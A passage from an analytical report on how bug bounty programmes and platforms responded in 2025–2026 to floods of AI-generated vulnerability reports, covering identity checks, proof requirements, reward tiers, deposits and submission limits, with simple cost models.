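The rule applied only to memory corruption, and only on two tiers. Go and the language used for Angular manage memory automatically, so memory corruption is rare in programs written in them. Most possible claims about the Go and Angular projects would therefore have fallen outside the rule.

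Extending it would have been difficult. A checking tool can detect an invalid memory access without knowing what the program is for, but no such general test exists for flaws in a program's logic. If a report claims that a user can see a page they shouldn't, someone has to know who is allowed to see it. Pesoli and colleagues make the same distinction, noting that logic flaws depend on the rules of the particular application. Many of the invalid reports may therefore have concerned flaws for which Google had no quick test, but that is conjecture.

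Another possible explanation is volume. Reviewers can quickly reject a report that lacks the required proof, but the requirement doesn't stop anyone from sending one, and people who submit reports automatically may never read the rules. At five minutes each, a thousand rejections take about 83 hours.

Google closed the whole category, although it could have continued to accept memory-corruption reports that came with an OSS-Fuzz reproduction. Perhaps the rule had worked poorly even where it applied, or Google found it simpler to stop everything while it redesigned the programme. It may also have decided that outsiders' fuzzing added too little to its own.

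The number of real flaws being found could also be part of the problem. GrapheneOS, which makes a security-focused version of Android, says AI discoveries from inside and outside Google have left the company "completely overwhelmed" and affected its handling of Android fixes. Keverenge reports this claim alongside the pause, but it concerns Android, and GrapheneOS does not run Google's open-source bounty. Google attributed the pause to invalid submissions.

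Having professional reviewers was not enough to keep this programme open. But Google could close the part that had become too great a burden and keep the rest running, whereas a volunteer project usually has one small team for everything. Chrome's bounty stayed open, and its reports are often easier for a machine to check. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes how Chrome's security team already used Gemini, the company's AI model, to automate much of finding, triaging and patching flaws.

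### Will programmes pay for fixes instead of reports?

Pesoli and colleagues argue that cheap AI-generated reports will change what bounties pay for. They use the word "bugonomics" for the study of how a vulnerability's value changes as parts of the work become cheaper. They divide the cost of dealing with flaws into five parts:

C = G + V + I + R + T

G is the cost of generating candidate reports, V of validating them, I of proving their impact, and R of preparing a fix with tests and an explanation. T is the cost of the recipient's work in prioritising, reviewing and releasing the fix.

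AI has most visibly reduced G, the cost of generating a finding. Anthropic ran its Mythos model a thousand times in one campaign for less than 20,000 USD and obtained several dozen findings. If "several dozen" means 24 to 48, each finding cost at most 417 to 833 USD to generate. Validation can cost as much or more. Pesoli and colleagues estimate that validating the 112 Firefox reports cost 5,600 to 56,000 USD, or 255 to 2,545 USD for each of the 22 accepted vulnerabilities. These validation figures are illustrations based on assumed hours and wages, because neither Anthropic nor Mozilla published the actual cost.

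They therefore predict that bounties will increasingly pay for "review-package quality" rather than "generated suspicion". A full package contains the patch, the affected code paths, an argument that an attacker could exploit the flaw, a test to catch the flaw if it returns, and a note of anything the fix might break. The sender would take on V and R, leaving the maintainers with a smaller T.

Pesoli and colleagues present Google's April announcement as a sign that the market is already moving the way they predict, so it can't also serve as an independent test of their prediction. It also supports the prediction only partly. Google's changes reward validation for both Android and Chrome, but they treat patches differently. For most Android flaws, Google said it would strongly reward reports that included a proposed patch. For Chrome, it asked for little more than a reproducer, because its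 own tools could suggest the fix.

The difference probably depends on who can write the fix more easily. Google has been automating that work for other projects too. According to Google's *From finding to fixing*, OSS-Fuzz can now attach patches written by CodeMender, an AI tool, to its reports of memory errors in C and C++ projects. During the trial phase, Google engineers check the patches before maintainers see them. A volunteer project without such tools has more to gain from an outsider's patch, if the patch is good.

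Google's decisions in October test the prediction better. The higher Chrome rewards fit it, since Google pays more when a reporter shows that an attacker could control what the program reads. The pause fits it less well, because Google stopped accepting product flaws as reports however good the evidence was. A programme that paid for complete packages could have rejected unsupported claims and still accepted flaws that came with a reproducer, a test and a patch.

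The Patch Rewards Program comes closest to what Pesoli and colleagues describe. It pays 100 to 15,000 USD for a security improvement, but only after the patch has stayed in the project for a month. A reporter who only suspects a flaw earns nothing. The waiting period also gives maintainers time to notice if the patch breaks something.

But somebody still has to review the patches that fail. The Internet Bug Bounty's similar rule did little to help volunteer reviewers. If an AI-written patch costs 5 USD to produce, a reward of 100 USD covers the cost if one patch in 20 succeeds, and a reward of 15,000 USD covers it if one in 3,000 does. Reviewing a bad patch can take longer than rejecting a bad report, because the reviewer has to work out what else the change affects.

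Pesoli and colleagues recognise this danger. They write that a maintainer can review one security fix by hand, but that a hundred fixes that subtly change a program's behaviour are hard for anyone to understand. For open-source projects, they propose counting accepted fixes per maintainer-hour. Google's rule that a patch must survive for a month tests only whether a fix lasts. To judge the whole programme, Google would also need to count the hours maintainers spend on patches they reject.

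Some of the most valuable findings now earn no bounty. Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026) lists 353 security fixes in the version of Chrome released on October 20. The first six entries are Critical flaws, and none has a reward listed beside it. Google found one, Xinyang Ge, whom one entry identifies as an Anthropic employee, reported four, and OpenAI's Codex Security reported the other. Independent researchers hoping to earn money from such flaws now compete with AI companies that report them for free.

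## Bugcrowd, HackerOne and GitHub: keeping rewards and restricting who may report

Many programmes kept paying for vulnerability reports in 2026, including those on the two big platforms, Bugcrowd and HackerOne. GitHub and Wordfence, which sells security software for WordPress websites, did too. All of them employ staff to read reports, and they responded to the flood of reports mainly by making them harder to submit and quicker to check.

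### Bugcrowd's queue in March

In March 2026 Bugcrowd announced that its queues had grown by more than 334% in three weeks, not counting legitimate reports that people had produced in traditional ways. According to Computing, most of the submissions were false positives or low-quality AI findings.

A queue can grow by a much larger percentage than submissions do. Suppose reviewers clear 500 reports a day and 1,000 are waiting. If submissions rise by 40%, from 500 to 700 a day, the queue grows by 200 a day and is 334% longer after about 17 days. Bugcrowd gave no totals, so its figure mainly shows how far the reviewers had fallen behind.

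Bugcrowd traced the reports to several kinds of sender. Newcomers were running AI agents without checking the agents' findings, and a smaller but growing group had built pipelines that sent near-identical reports in bulk. Some accounts belonged to security firms that appeared to be training AI systems. These firms sent thin reports from many accounts and used Bugcrowd's verdicts to teach their systems which findings were valid.

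Such a firm gains something even when Bugcrowd rejects its report, because the rejection is training data that it would otherwise have to pay an expert to produce. If v is the value of a verdict to the sender, the earlier condition for submitting a report becomes

p × B + r + v > c

If v is large enough, the firm would keep submitting reports even with a reward B of zero. Ending the bounty would then do little to stop the firm, but preventing it from using many accounts might.

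Ross McKerchar, the security chief at Sophos, told the Financial Times that experienced researchers were also "sometimes getting led on by the agents", Computing reports. Restrictions on weak or new accounts would at first miss these researchers because they have good records.

### Bans, identity checks and limits

Bugcrowd permanently bans accounts for "submission farming", its term for mass submission of the kind those firms practised. A banned person can appeal, but must prove who they are.

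Under its March rules, Bugcrowd reviews an account after ten invalid reports in a row, and may suspend it for 30 days if the reporter used AI or automation without checking the results properly. After ten invalid reports in total, the reporter must pass an identity check before submitting again. Neither threshold leads to an automatic ban, but Bugcrowd's later summary of its measures lists ten invalid reports among the grounds for one, so it may have tightened the rule or just described it loosely.

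The rule about ten invalid reports in a row separates careless reporters from careful ones fairly well. If each report has an independent 5% chance of being valid, the chance that an account's first ten are all invalid is 60%. With a 25% chance of being valid, that falls to 6%, and with a 50% chance, to about one in a thousand. The rule about ten invalid reports in total eventually applies to almost everyone. Even someone whose reports are valid 90% of the time will have ten invalid ones after about a hundred, but the penalty for that person is only a short identity check.

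If each of the ten reports takes three hours to triage, an account can use up 30 hours before either rule applies, and its owner can then open another. Bugcrowd therefore made identity checks compulsory from May for anyone reporting to its managed bounty programmes, whether their account was new or old. Reporters normally have to verify their identity only once. The checks stop a firm from opening accounts for invented people, though it can still ask twenty employees to verify one each.

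Identity checks also affect people with good reasons to stay anonymous. GitGuardian, a company that searches public code for leaked passwords and keys, objects that compulsory registration makes researchers give up their privacy to report a flaw. It quotes CISA's advice that US agencies should treat an anonymous report like any other, as "a gift". Bugcrowd partly answered this objection by exempting disclosure channels that pay nothing, so people can still report anonymously to organisations that have such a channel.

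Newcomers are better off under this rule than under Node.js's signal requirement, because they can prove their identity on their first day but need months to build a record of valid reports.

Bugcrowd also throttles accounts with poor results by limiting how many of their reports can await triage at once. If an account may have k reports open and triage takes T days, it can submit at most

k ÷ T

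reports a day. With a limit of five and a ten-day wait, for example, that is one every two days. The limit tightens automatically when reviewers fall behind, which a fixed daily cap would not do. It depends on the identity checks, because someone with twenty accounts would have twenty times the allowance.

The last restriction is a CAPTCHA, a test meant to show that a person is at the keyboard. Every reporter, including those using the unpaid channels, has to submit through a browser that has passed one. This blocks scripts that send reports straight to the platform, but someone pasting in unread AI output can pass the test in seconds. It also makes honest reporting in bulk harder. When GitGuardian found leaked keys belonging to hundreds of companies, it could automate emails to them but struggled to file platform reports on that scale.

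### A faster queue for proven reporters

Bugcrowd used to order its queue by severity, which gave reporters another reason to exaggerate, at least where reviewers began with the reporter's own rating. Under a newer scheme, Bugcrowd moves reports from its most accurate researchers ahead of the rest, marks their profiles with a badge and gives them priority for invitation-only programmes. It chooses these researchers by their accuracy, volume and consistency over time, but keeps the exact threshold secret.

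The scheme addresses a complaint from experienced researchers, whom bounty programmes badly need to keep. According to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026), Shubham Shah, a co-founder of the security company Assetnote, said that slow reviews were taking the joy out of reporting. After contributing for a decade, he could not see himself sending original research to programmes that did not distinguish him from someone with no credibility.

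Reviewers have a fixed number of hours, so moving some reports forward makes the others wait longer. A newcomer's report of a serious flaw could now wait behind an expert's report of a minor one. The badge may also influence the verdict. Zheng and colleagues examined 259 pairs of closely similar HackerOne reports with different outcomes. The reporter with the higher reputation got the better outcome in 60% of the pairs, and the reporter with the lower reputation did in 25%. In the rest, the two had equal reputations. Some pairs involved different programmes, where the same weakness can matter more or less, so the gap is not all bias. But showing programme owners a badge is unlikely to narrow it.

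Bugcrowd promised to monitor its changes but released no figures on queue length or report quality afterwards. It introduced most of the measures between March and May, so even good totals for the summer would not show which measure had worked.

### HackerOne's steady 25%

HackerOne received a record 46,947 submissions in March 2026, 76% more than in March 2025, according to *The Vulnerability Apocalypse Is a Remediation Crisis* (Rice, 2026). Alex Rice, the company's co-founder and technology chief, said the share of valid reports stayed at roughly 25% as submissions grew.

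| | March 2025 | March 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All submissions | about 26,700 | 46,947 | 20,300 |
| Valid | 6,700 | 11,700 | 5,100 |
| Invalid | 20,000 | 35,200 | 15,200 |

Reviewers still read four reports for each valid one, so the triage work per confirmed flaw has not changed, but the total work has grown. If a report takes one hour on average, the extra 20,300 reports a month would need about 127 more full-time reviewers. A customer who hears that quality is stable may not realise that there are 15,200 more invalid reports a month.

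These figures compare only two months, and the later one was the busiest ever. The 25% is also an average across very different programmes. curl's confirmed rate on the same platform was about 5% in 2025, so others must have done much better than average. The average could have stayed level while small public programmes got worse and invitation-only ones improved.

Critical and High flaws made up 32% of valid reports, compared with 26 to 28% in the past, so the number of serious flaws reported roughly doubled in a year. But customers fixed only about 19% more vulnerabilities than a year earlier. If they had been keeping pace in March 2025, they would have fallen behind by about 3,800 valid reports in March 2026 alone.

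Platforms earn their money from programmes that keep running, and HackerOne also sells tools for coping with the volume. Rice's article ends with an advertisement for one of them. In July HackerOne's chief executive published an opinion piece titled *AI Won't Make Bug Bounty Hunters Obsolete. It Makes Them Indispensable* (Sprague, 2026). None of this makes the count of submissions wrong, but HackerOne decides which reports count as valid, and an outsider cannot check the 25%. HackerOne also has a commercial interest in reporting the growing backlog, though doing so may look like an admission against interest, because the advertised product is meant to solve that problem.

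HackerOne's annual report offers better evidence that AI-generated reports can be good. According to SecurityBrief, fully autonomous agents submitted more than 560 valid reports with a success rate of 49%, which implies about 1,140 attempts. If "success" means the same as "valid" in Rice's figures, those agents did about twice as well as the average reporter. Their developers probably put a lot of work into checking findings before submission, which would explain why the agents did so much better than the pipelines that overwhelmed Bugcrowd.

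### Using AI to triage reports

HackerOne's own AI system, Hai, screens incoming reports first. Working alongside human analysts, it classifies each report, checks for duplicates and tries to validate the finding. Someone also has to confirm that the report is within the programme's scope, rate its severity and send it to the right team. Rice says the company could not process its current volume of reports without this investment, but gives no error rates for Hai.

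The GPT-5 test by Zheng and colleagues gives some idea of what those errors might be. The researchers collected 9,942 published HackerOne reports from 316 programmes, 8,542 of them valid and 1,400 invalid. On a test set of 1,989 of these reports, GPT-5 was right 82% of the time but missed most of the invalid ones.

That accuracy is worse than it sounds, because 86% of the reports were valid and accepting every report would therefore have been right 86% of the time. RoBERTa, a much smaller and older language model that the researchers had trained on HackerOne reports, reached 88% accuracy but caught only 43% of the invalid reports.

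They then tried giving GPT-5 more of what a human reviewer knows. This part of the study covered only information disclosure, meaning flaws that expose private data. Adding the programme's list of covered websites reduced accuracy from 78% to 70%, probably because a list of addresses is little help in working out why a report is wrong. Past cases did help. For each new report, the system looked up to three similar ones that reviewers had already judged, along with the reasons for any rejections. GPT-5 then caught 86% of the invalid reports, up from 29%, and accepted 89% of the valid ones.

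The table applies those rates to HackerOne's mix, in which only a quarter of reports are valid. It assumes 1,000 reports and a reviewer who reads only the ones the model accepts.

| Filter | Reports left to read | Valid reports kept | Valid reports lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 250 | 0 |
| GPT-5 alone | about 750 | 218 | 32 |
| GPT-5 with past cases | about 330 | 223 | 27 |

The better filter cuts the reading by two-thirds but discards about one in nine valid reports. At HackerOne's volume in March, that would be nearly 1,300 valid reports a month. A safer design is to use the model to order reports for human review, so that a mistake delays a valid report instead of rejecting it.

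Looking up past cases also works best for mistakes people have made before, because a report of a new kind of made-up flaw has no close precedent.

### GitHub asks for a working exploit

GitHub told bug reporters in mid-May 2026 that it would judge submissions more strictly. It mainly requires a working proof of concept that shows what an attacker could achieve. GitHub considers a report incomplete if it says a weakness "could lead to" something harmful without showing it. Reporters may use any AI tool but must validate its output before submitting it. GitHub also wants short reports, with a summary, steps to reproduce the problem and a statement of its impact.

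GitHub's list of ineligible findings covers common claims that rarely matter. It includes claims about the settings that help mail servers recognise forged email, ways of discovering which usernames exist, and missing security headers, which are instructions a website can send to browsers. A missing header still counts if the reporter demonstrates an attack that depends on it. GitHub closes ineligible reports as "not applicable", which lowers the sender's reputation on HackerOne.

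Reporters can sometimes avoid the penalty easily. Socket describes one who submitted AI slop, then closed their own report as "not applicable" and so lost no reputation. The list still saves time because a reviewer can reject a listed claim in minutes without investigating it.

GitHub also clarified its scope by explaining which risks its users are responsible for. Many reports described someone being harmed after downloading a malicious code repository or asking an AI tool to analyse untrusted text. These reports were often well written and technically accurate. GitHub says the user chose to trust the content, so the attack does not usually bypass any of its security controls. Requiring a proof of concept would not have filtered out these reports, because the attacks work as described. The disagreement is about who should prevent them, and publishing GitHub's position once takes less work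 than repeating it to every reporter.

Valid but minor findings that lead to a fix now earn GitHub merchandise instead of money. This weakens the incentive to report trivial bugs in bulk, but also removes the small first payments that beginners could once hope for.

### When a proof would be a crime

A proof of concept for curl runs on the reporter's own machine and harms nobody, but GitGuardian found that a strict demand for proof can work badly for flaws in a company's live systems.

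GitGuardian's researchers had found leaked private keys that belonged to valid website certificates. A certificate proves a site's identity to browsers, so anyone who has the matching key can impersonate the site to visitors whose traffic they intercept. The researchers reported the leaks to the companies, in some cases through HackerOne and Bugcrowd because the companies took reports there. The triagers asked for a proof of concept every time.

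GitGuardian could have supplied one only by decrypting real visitors' traffic or impersonating a working service. Either could have had severe legal consequences, and GitGuardian declined. The platforms closed most of the reports as "informative", and none of the companies revoked the certificates. GitGuardian eventually went to the authorities that had issued them.

GitGuardian sells a service for detecting leaked secrets, so it has a commercial interest in companies taking such leaks seriously. But its objection is sound, and it applies to any rule that accepts only a completed attack as proof. Anyone can check harmlessly, on their own computer, whether a private key matches the public key in a certificate, and a reviewer can repeat the check in minutes. A match is enough reason for the company to revoke the certificate, even though it does not demonstrate an interception.

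Programmes could therefore ask for the strongest proof that a reporter can produce safely and legally, and specify what that proof is for each type of flaw. GitHub's insistence on "real exploitation" is reasonable where people can attack their own accounts and repositories, but requiring it for a leaked key would repeat the platforms' mistake.

Some programmes exclude reports of leaked credentials. A platform representative told GitGuardian that paying for them could encourage a market in stolen passwords. GitGuardian would rather make reporters disclose where they found the credential. A programme could also accept such reports without paying, which would remove the incentive to buy stolen passwords and still let the company cancel them.

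### GitHub's two tiers

GitHub's queue was still growing in July despite the May rules, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). That month the company announced that it would cut public rewards by at least half at every severity level from July 27. A Critical flaw now earns a fixed 10,000 USD, down from 20,000 to 30,000 or more, while members of a permanent, invitation-only VIP tier receive 30,000 or more.

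GitHub (2026) said it wanted to remain accessible to all researchers but needed "a baseline that keeps the program workable for everyone". It kept the old rewards for reports submitted before the change. This was fair to people already waiting, but it also gave everyone else a few days to submit their findings under the old terms.

GitHub's two tiers keep the incentive for established researchers and reduce it for newcomers, whose reports are more often wrong. A newcomer who finds a Critical flaw now earns a third of what a VIP would get for the same discovery. Paying for the reporter's record as well as the flaw makes sense if the record saves GitHub triage time, but the newcomer has done the same work and protected the same users.

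The cut probably deters careless reporters less than its size suggests. If ten minutes of prompting costs 5 USD, as assumed earlier, a reporter breaks even on a 10,000 USD reward with a one in 2,000 chance of winning it.

### Wordfence: more reports, a falling share

Wordfence pays for reports of flaws in WordPress plugins and themes written by other companies and volunteers. It passes the reports on to those developers and uses the findings in the firewall it sells. The reports have commercial value to Wordfence because paying customers get new firewall protection immediately, while everyone else gets it after 30 days.

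Wordfence's monthly figures are unusually complete. In August 2025 it received 438 submissions, of which 117 were valid and eligible for a reward (Wordfence, 2025). Wordfence reported that it received 1,718 in March 2026 and accepted 318. The table adds the counts for December (Wordfence, 2026) and April (Wordfence, 2026).

| Month | Submissions | In scope | Out of scope | Rejected | Duplicate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
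| August 2025 | 438 | 117 (27%) | 199 (45%) | 95 (22%) | 27 (6%) |
| December 2025 | 759 | 149 (20%) | 329 (43%) | 198 (26%) | 83 (11%) |
| March 2026 | 1,718 | 318 (19%) | 306 (18%) | 748 (44%) | 346 (20%) |
| April 2026 | 1,288 | 180 (14%) | 165 (13%) | 572 (44%) | 371 (29%) |

The share of Wordfence's reports that qualified for a reward fell by almost half, while HackerOne's stayed at 25%. Wordfence's staff read fewer than four reports for each one they paid for in August, and seven in April. Out-of-scope reports may describe real flaws, for example in plugins that too few sites use, so the share of true reports is higher than the table's first percentage. But the share of reports that were rejected also doubled.

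AI use rose over the same period, from 16% of reports in late November, when Wordfence began asking reporters about it, to about 66% by spring, according to Wordfence's *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026). The company says reporters have no reason to lie because the reward is the same whether or not they use AI, though some may still have feared that a reviewer would take them less seriously.

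The same article reports that volume has grown 453% since October, but the monthly totals show an increase of about 253%, from 486 submissions in October (Wordfence, 2025) to 1,718 in March. The article may be comparing single weeks. Even the smaller increase was more than the staff could handle unaided, and they now use a group of AI agents to help with triage.

Wordfence's rewards are modest. In April it paid 37,054 USD, or 206 USD per accepted report and 29 USD per report received. Even 29 USD is well above 5 USD for ten minutes of prompting. Small rewards evidently do not keep AI-assisted reporters away when submitting costs so little.

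Duplicate reports grew fastest, from 27 in August to 371 in April. Patchstack, which runs another bounty for WordPress flaws, has also seen substantial spikes in duplicates. Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel, explained in a note quoted by Help Net Security that people who use the same AI tools tend to find the same bugs.

Identity checks and demands for proof do little to reduce duplicates, because a duplicate can come from a real person with a good record and a working exploit. Language models can save reviewers time by spotting reports of the same bug, but they don't save the reporters' time. In April, Wordfence received about two duplicates for every report it accepted. If most of the duplicates repeated real, eligible flaws, someone who had found such a flaw had only about a one-in-three chance of being first. Spending a day testing a bug before reporting it makes it more likely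 that someone else will report it first, in which case the researcher has lost that day.

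## Deposits and submission limits: making reporters bear a cost

In most bug bounty programmes, someone who sends a bad report loses a few minutes and perhaps some reputation. Bram Cohen, who created the file-sharing system BitTorrent, proposed in *Bug Bounty Submissions Should Require Deposits* that senders also put down money. He wrote that his company had spent significant engineering time on worthless reports. The bounty platforms filtered out many of them, but had to forward those that only the company's own engineers could judge.

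Cohen charitably assumed that many senders had trained AI models to find bugs and had some real success. But even a report with a 1% chance of being right is now worth sending, because the company does all the work of checking it. Cohen thought a deposit of even 100 USD would probably make a huge difference. Ideally, the company would refund it for any earnest report, even a mistaken one.

Several bug bounty platforms for cryptocurrency software already require something like a deposit. They mostly cover smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. The rewards can be very large, and most reporters presumably have a digital wallet to pay from.

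### Refundable deposits and a fee that nobody keeps

That October, one of these platforms, Cantina, announced in its *Changelog* (2025) that programmes could choose to require a deposit. Its examples use deposits of 10 and 100 USD. A reporter gets the money back if the report is valid, out of scope or honestly wrong. Under Cantina's *Deposits for Bounty Submissions*, the reporter loses it for spam, a low-effort or AI-generated report, an exaggerated severity rating or repeated abuse.

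Sherlock, a competitor, requires a deposit for most of its programmes and gives the amount in each listing, according to its *Bug Bounties*. It is less forgiving of some honest mistakes. Under Sherlock's *Platform Rules*, a reporter loses the deposit if the bug was already publicly known or reported in an earlier audit, even if they only overlooked a paragraph in an old audit. The programme must, however, have clear evidence that the bug was public before the report arrived.

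The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, makes reporters "burn" a small amount of ether, Ethereum's currency, to unlock the submission form. Burning destroys the ether permanently, so the fee is never refunded. Reporters can't overlook this requirement as they could curl's threats to ban them. The foundation also requires a working proof of concept and discards reports without one, often without replying.

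### How large a deposit has to be

A deposit adds one term to the reporter's sum. If D is the deposit and q is the chance of losing it, a reporter who cares only about the payoff submits when

p × B + r > c + q × D

As before, p is the chance of acceptance, B the reward, r the value of credit and c the cost of producing the report.

Suppose a speculative report has a 1% chance of acceptance, takes almost no effort to write, and comes from someone who doesn't care about credit. At curl's average reward of 1,150 USD, its expected reward is 11.50 USD. If the programme keeps the deposit every time it rejects such a report, the chance of losing the deposit, q, is 99%. The report then becomes unprofitable once the deposit, D, exceeds 11.50 ÷ 0.99, or about 11.62 USD. Cantina's example deposit of 10 USD is slightly too small to deter it.

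However, reviewers can keep the deposit only if they recognise the report as spam. In the first half of 2025, the curl team recognised only about 21% of its invalid reports as AI slop. If q is about 21%, the deposit has to exceed 55 USD.

A careful reporter who is right 30% of the time earns an average of 345 USD per report from the same bounty. If each report takes a day's work, which costs 240 USD at the 30 USD an hour assumed earlier, the reporter gains 105 USD. The table compares the two reporters' average gain per report, assuming reviewers can always tell spam from an honest error.

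| Rule | Speculative report, 1% chance | Careful report, 30% chance |
|---|---|---|
| No deposit | 11.50 USD | 105 USD |
| 12 USD deposit, honest errors refunded | -0.38 USD | 105 USD |
| 100 USD deposit, honest errors refunded | -87.50 USD | 105 USD |
| 100 USD deposit, kept after every rejection | -87.50 USD | 35 USD |
| 100 USD fee, never refunded | -88.50 USD | 5 USD |

With refunds, the careful reporter loses only the use of the money while waiting. If the programme takes a separate 100 USD deposit for each report, ten open reports could tie up 1,000 USD. Without refunds, the same deposit takes either two-thirds or almost all of the careful reporter's gain. Reviewers will make some mistakes, but the careful reporter can afford them. If reviewers treat one in ten of that reporter's honest errors as spam, a 100 USD deposit costs the reporter an average of 7 USD per report.

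The deposit has to rise with the reward. Sherlock lists a minimum reward of 100,000 USD for a Critical flaw in Aave V4, a cryptocurrency lending system. A programme that kept the deposit after every rejection would need to ask for about 1,010 USD to make a 1% chance at that reward unprofitable. A 10 USD deposit would deter only people whose chance was below one in 10,000. But many honest newcomers can't spare 1,010 USD for several weeks, even if they are sure to get it back.

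A deposit also gives reporters a reason to test their findings, which the reward alone mostly fails to do. Suppose a model produces a candidate flaw that has a 50% chance of being real. If reviewers treat every untested false report as spam, a reporter who submits it untested loses the 100 USD deposit half the time, or 50 USD on average. For a reporter who values their time at 30 USD an hour, it is worth spending up to an hour and 40 minutes to check whether the flaw exists. The four hours of testing in the earlier example would still cost more than they save, though a larger deposit would change that.

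Deposits don't deter people who sincerely believe a model's false claim. Someone who thinks their report has an 80% chance of success expects 920 USD and will readily deposit 100 USD. If the programme refunds deposits for honest errors, that person loses nothing and may do it again. Many of curl's reporters in 2025 may have sincerely believed their reports, so a deposit with a generous refund policy could have left much of the queue in place.

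The forfeited money would not pay for the reviewers either. One reader of Stenberg's July 2025 post suggested a 25 USD fee, reasoning that someone who rejected two slop reports an hour would bring in 50 USD. But by Stenberg's figures, each report takes 1.5 to 12 person-hours, so the fee would bring in about 2 to 17 USD per hour of work.

### Rationing reports and holding back rewards

Immunefi, another cryptocurrency platform, limits newcomers to one report every 24 hours until their first paid report (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026, *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era*). An honest beginner with two findings has to wait a day to report the second, and someone else may report it first. But a daily limit does not make speculative reports unprofitable. Someone who sends one report a day, each with a 1% chance of a 1,150 USD reward, earns 11.50 USD a day on average and can expect to wait about 100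 days for the payment that lifts the limit.

Triaging thirty such reports a month at three hours each would take 90 hours, and a second account would double that. Immunefi therefore bans all accounts of anyone who opens extra ones to get around the limit. Bugcrowd's *Submission Limits for MBB Programs* instead sets a limit of five open reports at a time and exempts proven reporters.

Code4rena, which ran contests to find flaws in smart contracts, tied its limits to past accuracy. Its signal score had the same name as HackerOne's but a simpler formula. Code4rena's *Signal metrics* defines signal as a person's valid High and Medium findings divided by all the findings they submitted at those levels. The score stays blank until they have submitted at least three.

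| Signal | Reports allowed per contest | With verified identity and tax details |
|---|---|---|
| Blank or below 0.2 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.2 to just under 0.4 | 2 | 10 |
| 0.4 or above | 10 | No limit |

The careful reporter from the earlier example, who is right 30% of the time, may send two reports, or ten after showing identity and tax documents. Someone with five candidate findings and one slot has to choose the best, because sending a weak report uses up the slot for a stronger one. The limit gives people a reason to test their findings before submitting, without anyone having to handle money.

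The drawback of submission limits is that a newcomer who finds three real flaws can report only one or two. This matters less in a contest, where many people examine the same code at once, than in a standing bounty, where nobody else may be looking. Code4rena let people without a score who ranked in the top 50 on Sherlock, Cantina or Immunefi ask for the highest tier's limits in their first three contests.

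Code4rena decided in 2026 to close, and Immunefi is taking on its bounty customers, according to AMBCrypto's *Immunefi takes over Code4rena’s ‘wardens’* (2026). The article does not link the closure to the submission limits or to bad reports.

Even before the flood of AI reports, Sherlock withheld payment in its contests from reporters with too few valid submissions. It received hundreds of invalid reports in every contest, and at first it charged a penalty for each in USDC, a digital token worth one US dollar. Sherlock's *Meeting the Payout Criteria* describes the rule that replaced the penalty, which counted contests from July 2023 onwards. Reporters receive no money until they have submitted at least two valid issues and at least 20% of their submissions have been valid. Once they meet both conditions, Sherlock pays everything it owes them.

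The 20% condition limits how many bad reports a single account can profitably send. Requiring two valid issues stops people from opening a new account for every guess and collecting whenever one succeeds. If s is the chance that Sherlock eventually releases the reward, the reporter's condition becomes

p × s × B + r > c

For a reporter whose reports are valid 1% of the time, s is close to zero, and the chance of having at least two valid reports after ten is about 0.4%. A reporter whose reports are valid 30% of the time will normally qualify in the end, but has a 15% chance of having fewer than two valid reports after the first ten.

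Reporters don't have to pay a deposit, because the withheld reward serves as one. Sherlock only has to judge whether each issue is valid, not the reporter's motives, so an honest mistake counts as heavily as spam, and someone who finds one serious flaw and never enters another contest may never be paid. Sherlock now lists these contests as deprecated.

### Would a refundable deposit have suited curl?

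In July 2025 Stenberg called a refundable fee hostile but expected it to slow the reports down significantly. He also said that neither curl nor HackerOne had a system for collecting it, and that "managing money is painful". When he ended the bounty six months later, he objected that international payments are complicated, that chargebacks and complaints create work, and that a charge would exclude some people who had found real flaws.

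Refunding the deposit only partly answers the last objection. A refund reduces the expected cost to almost nothing for someone who reports a real vulnerability, but they still need the money upfront and a way to send it. Oyama and colleagues point out that deposits weigh more heavily on researchers without conventional banking. A $100 deposit is also much harder to afford for a student in Lagos than for a consultant in Stockholm.

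Refunds make the payment problems worse, since each honest report involves two transfers instead of one. Reporters who have just lost a deposit and think the decision was unfair are also more likely to ask their bank to reverse the payment, which is called a chargeback.

Cryptocurrency avoids chargebacks because a blockchain payment is final. Cantina at first accepted only USDC deposits on Ethereum's main network, which excluded anyone who didn't use it. An earlier version of Cantina's *Deposits for Bounty Submissions* said reporters would be able to withdraw unused balances "in the future", so a refunded deposit could stay on the platform for some time. Cantina has since moved to the payment company Stripe. Cantina's staff still have to recover money by hand when someone sends it to the wrong address or in the wrong token, which is the kind of work Stenberg wanted to avoid.

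A platform could handle deposits for a project like curl, but HackerOne had no such feature in 2025. One of Stenberg's readers suggested asking new users for a deposit only if they wanted to be eligible for a reward. Anyone could then report a flaw for free, which would address most of the concern about excluding people. The maintainers would still have to read the free reports, including those from people who wanted credit or had been misled by a model.

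### Who decides what was honest?

To decide whether to refund a deposit, someone has to judge why the report was wrong. The text alone is often poor evidence of that, as curl's rejected report from andrewml showed, and the deposit gives the sender a financial stake in the decision.

Cantina's rules say it will keep the deposit for an AI-generated report and refund it for a careful, legitimate mistake, but a report can be both. Stenberg thought by April 2026 that almost everyone reporting to curl used AI. If reviewers took the AI rule literally, nearly every wrong report would cost its sender the deposit. Cantina also later dropped the word "intentional" from its rule penalising exaggerated severity.

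Whoever judges a report may also profit from rejecting it. Oyama and colleagues say Cantina keeps forfeited deposits, and at Sherlock the company whose software is being tested makes the final decision on each report. The deposits are small compared with the rewards, and a company that wanted to cheat reporters could already save far more by rejecting a valid report. But deposits make it possible to profit from a bounty that never attracts a valid report. Cohen warned that scammers could set up bounties for fake projects full of holes, collect the deposits and refuse to pay. Cantina has a mediation process for reporters who dispute a client's decision, though someone who has lost 10 USD will probably not use it.

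If arguments about earnestness became too much trouble, Cohen would instead charge a fee and let the reviewer decide whether to refund it. That might end the arguments, but it gives the reviewer more power over the money. A commenter on his post suggested giving forfeited deposits to charity, so that nobody at the programme would gain from being strict. The Ethereum Foundation's burn has the same advantage and doesn't require anyone to judge good faith. People with real findings also have to pay, but a small fee hardly matters to someone about to receive a large reward.

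None of these platforms appears to have published figures on how its deposit or limit affected the number or quality of reports. Cantina said its deposit "helps reduce noise" on the day it announced the option, before it could have had results. The Ethereum Foundation warns that replies may be slow because of a large increase in reports, but does not say whether the increase came before or after it introduced the burn.

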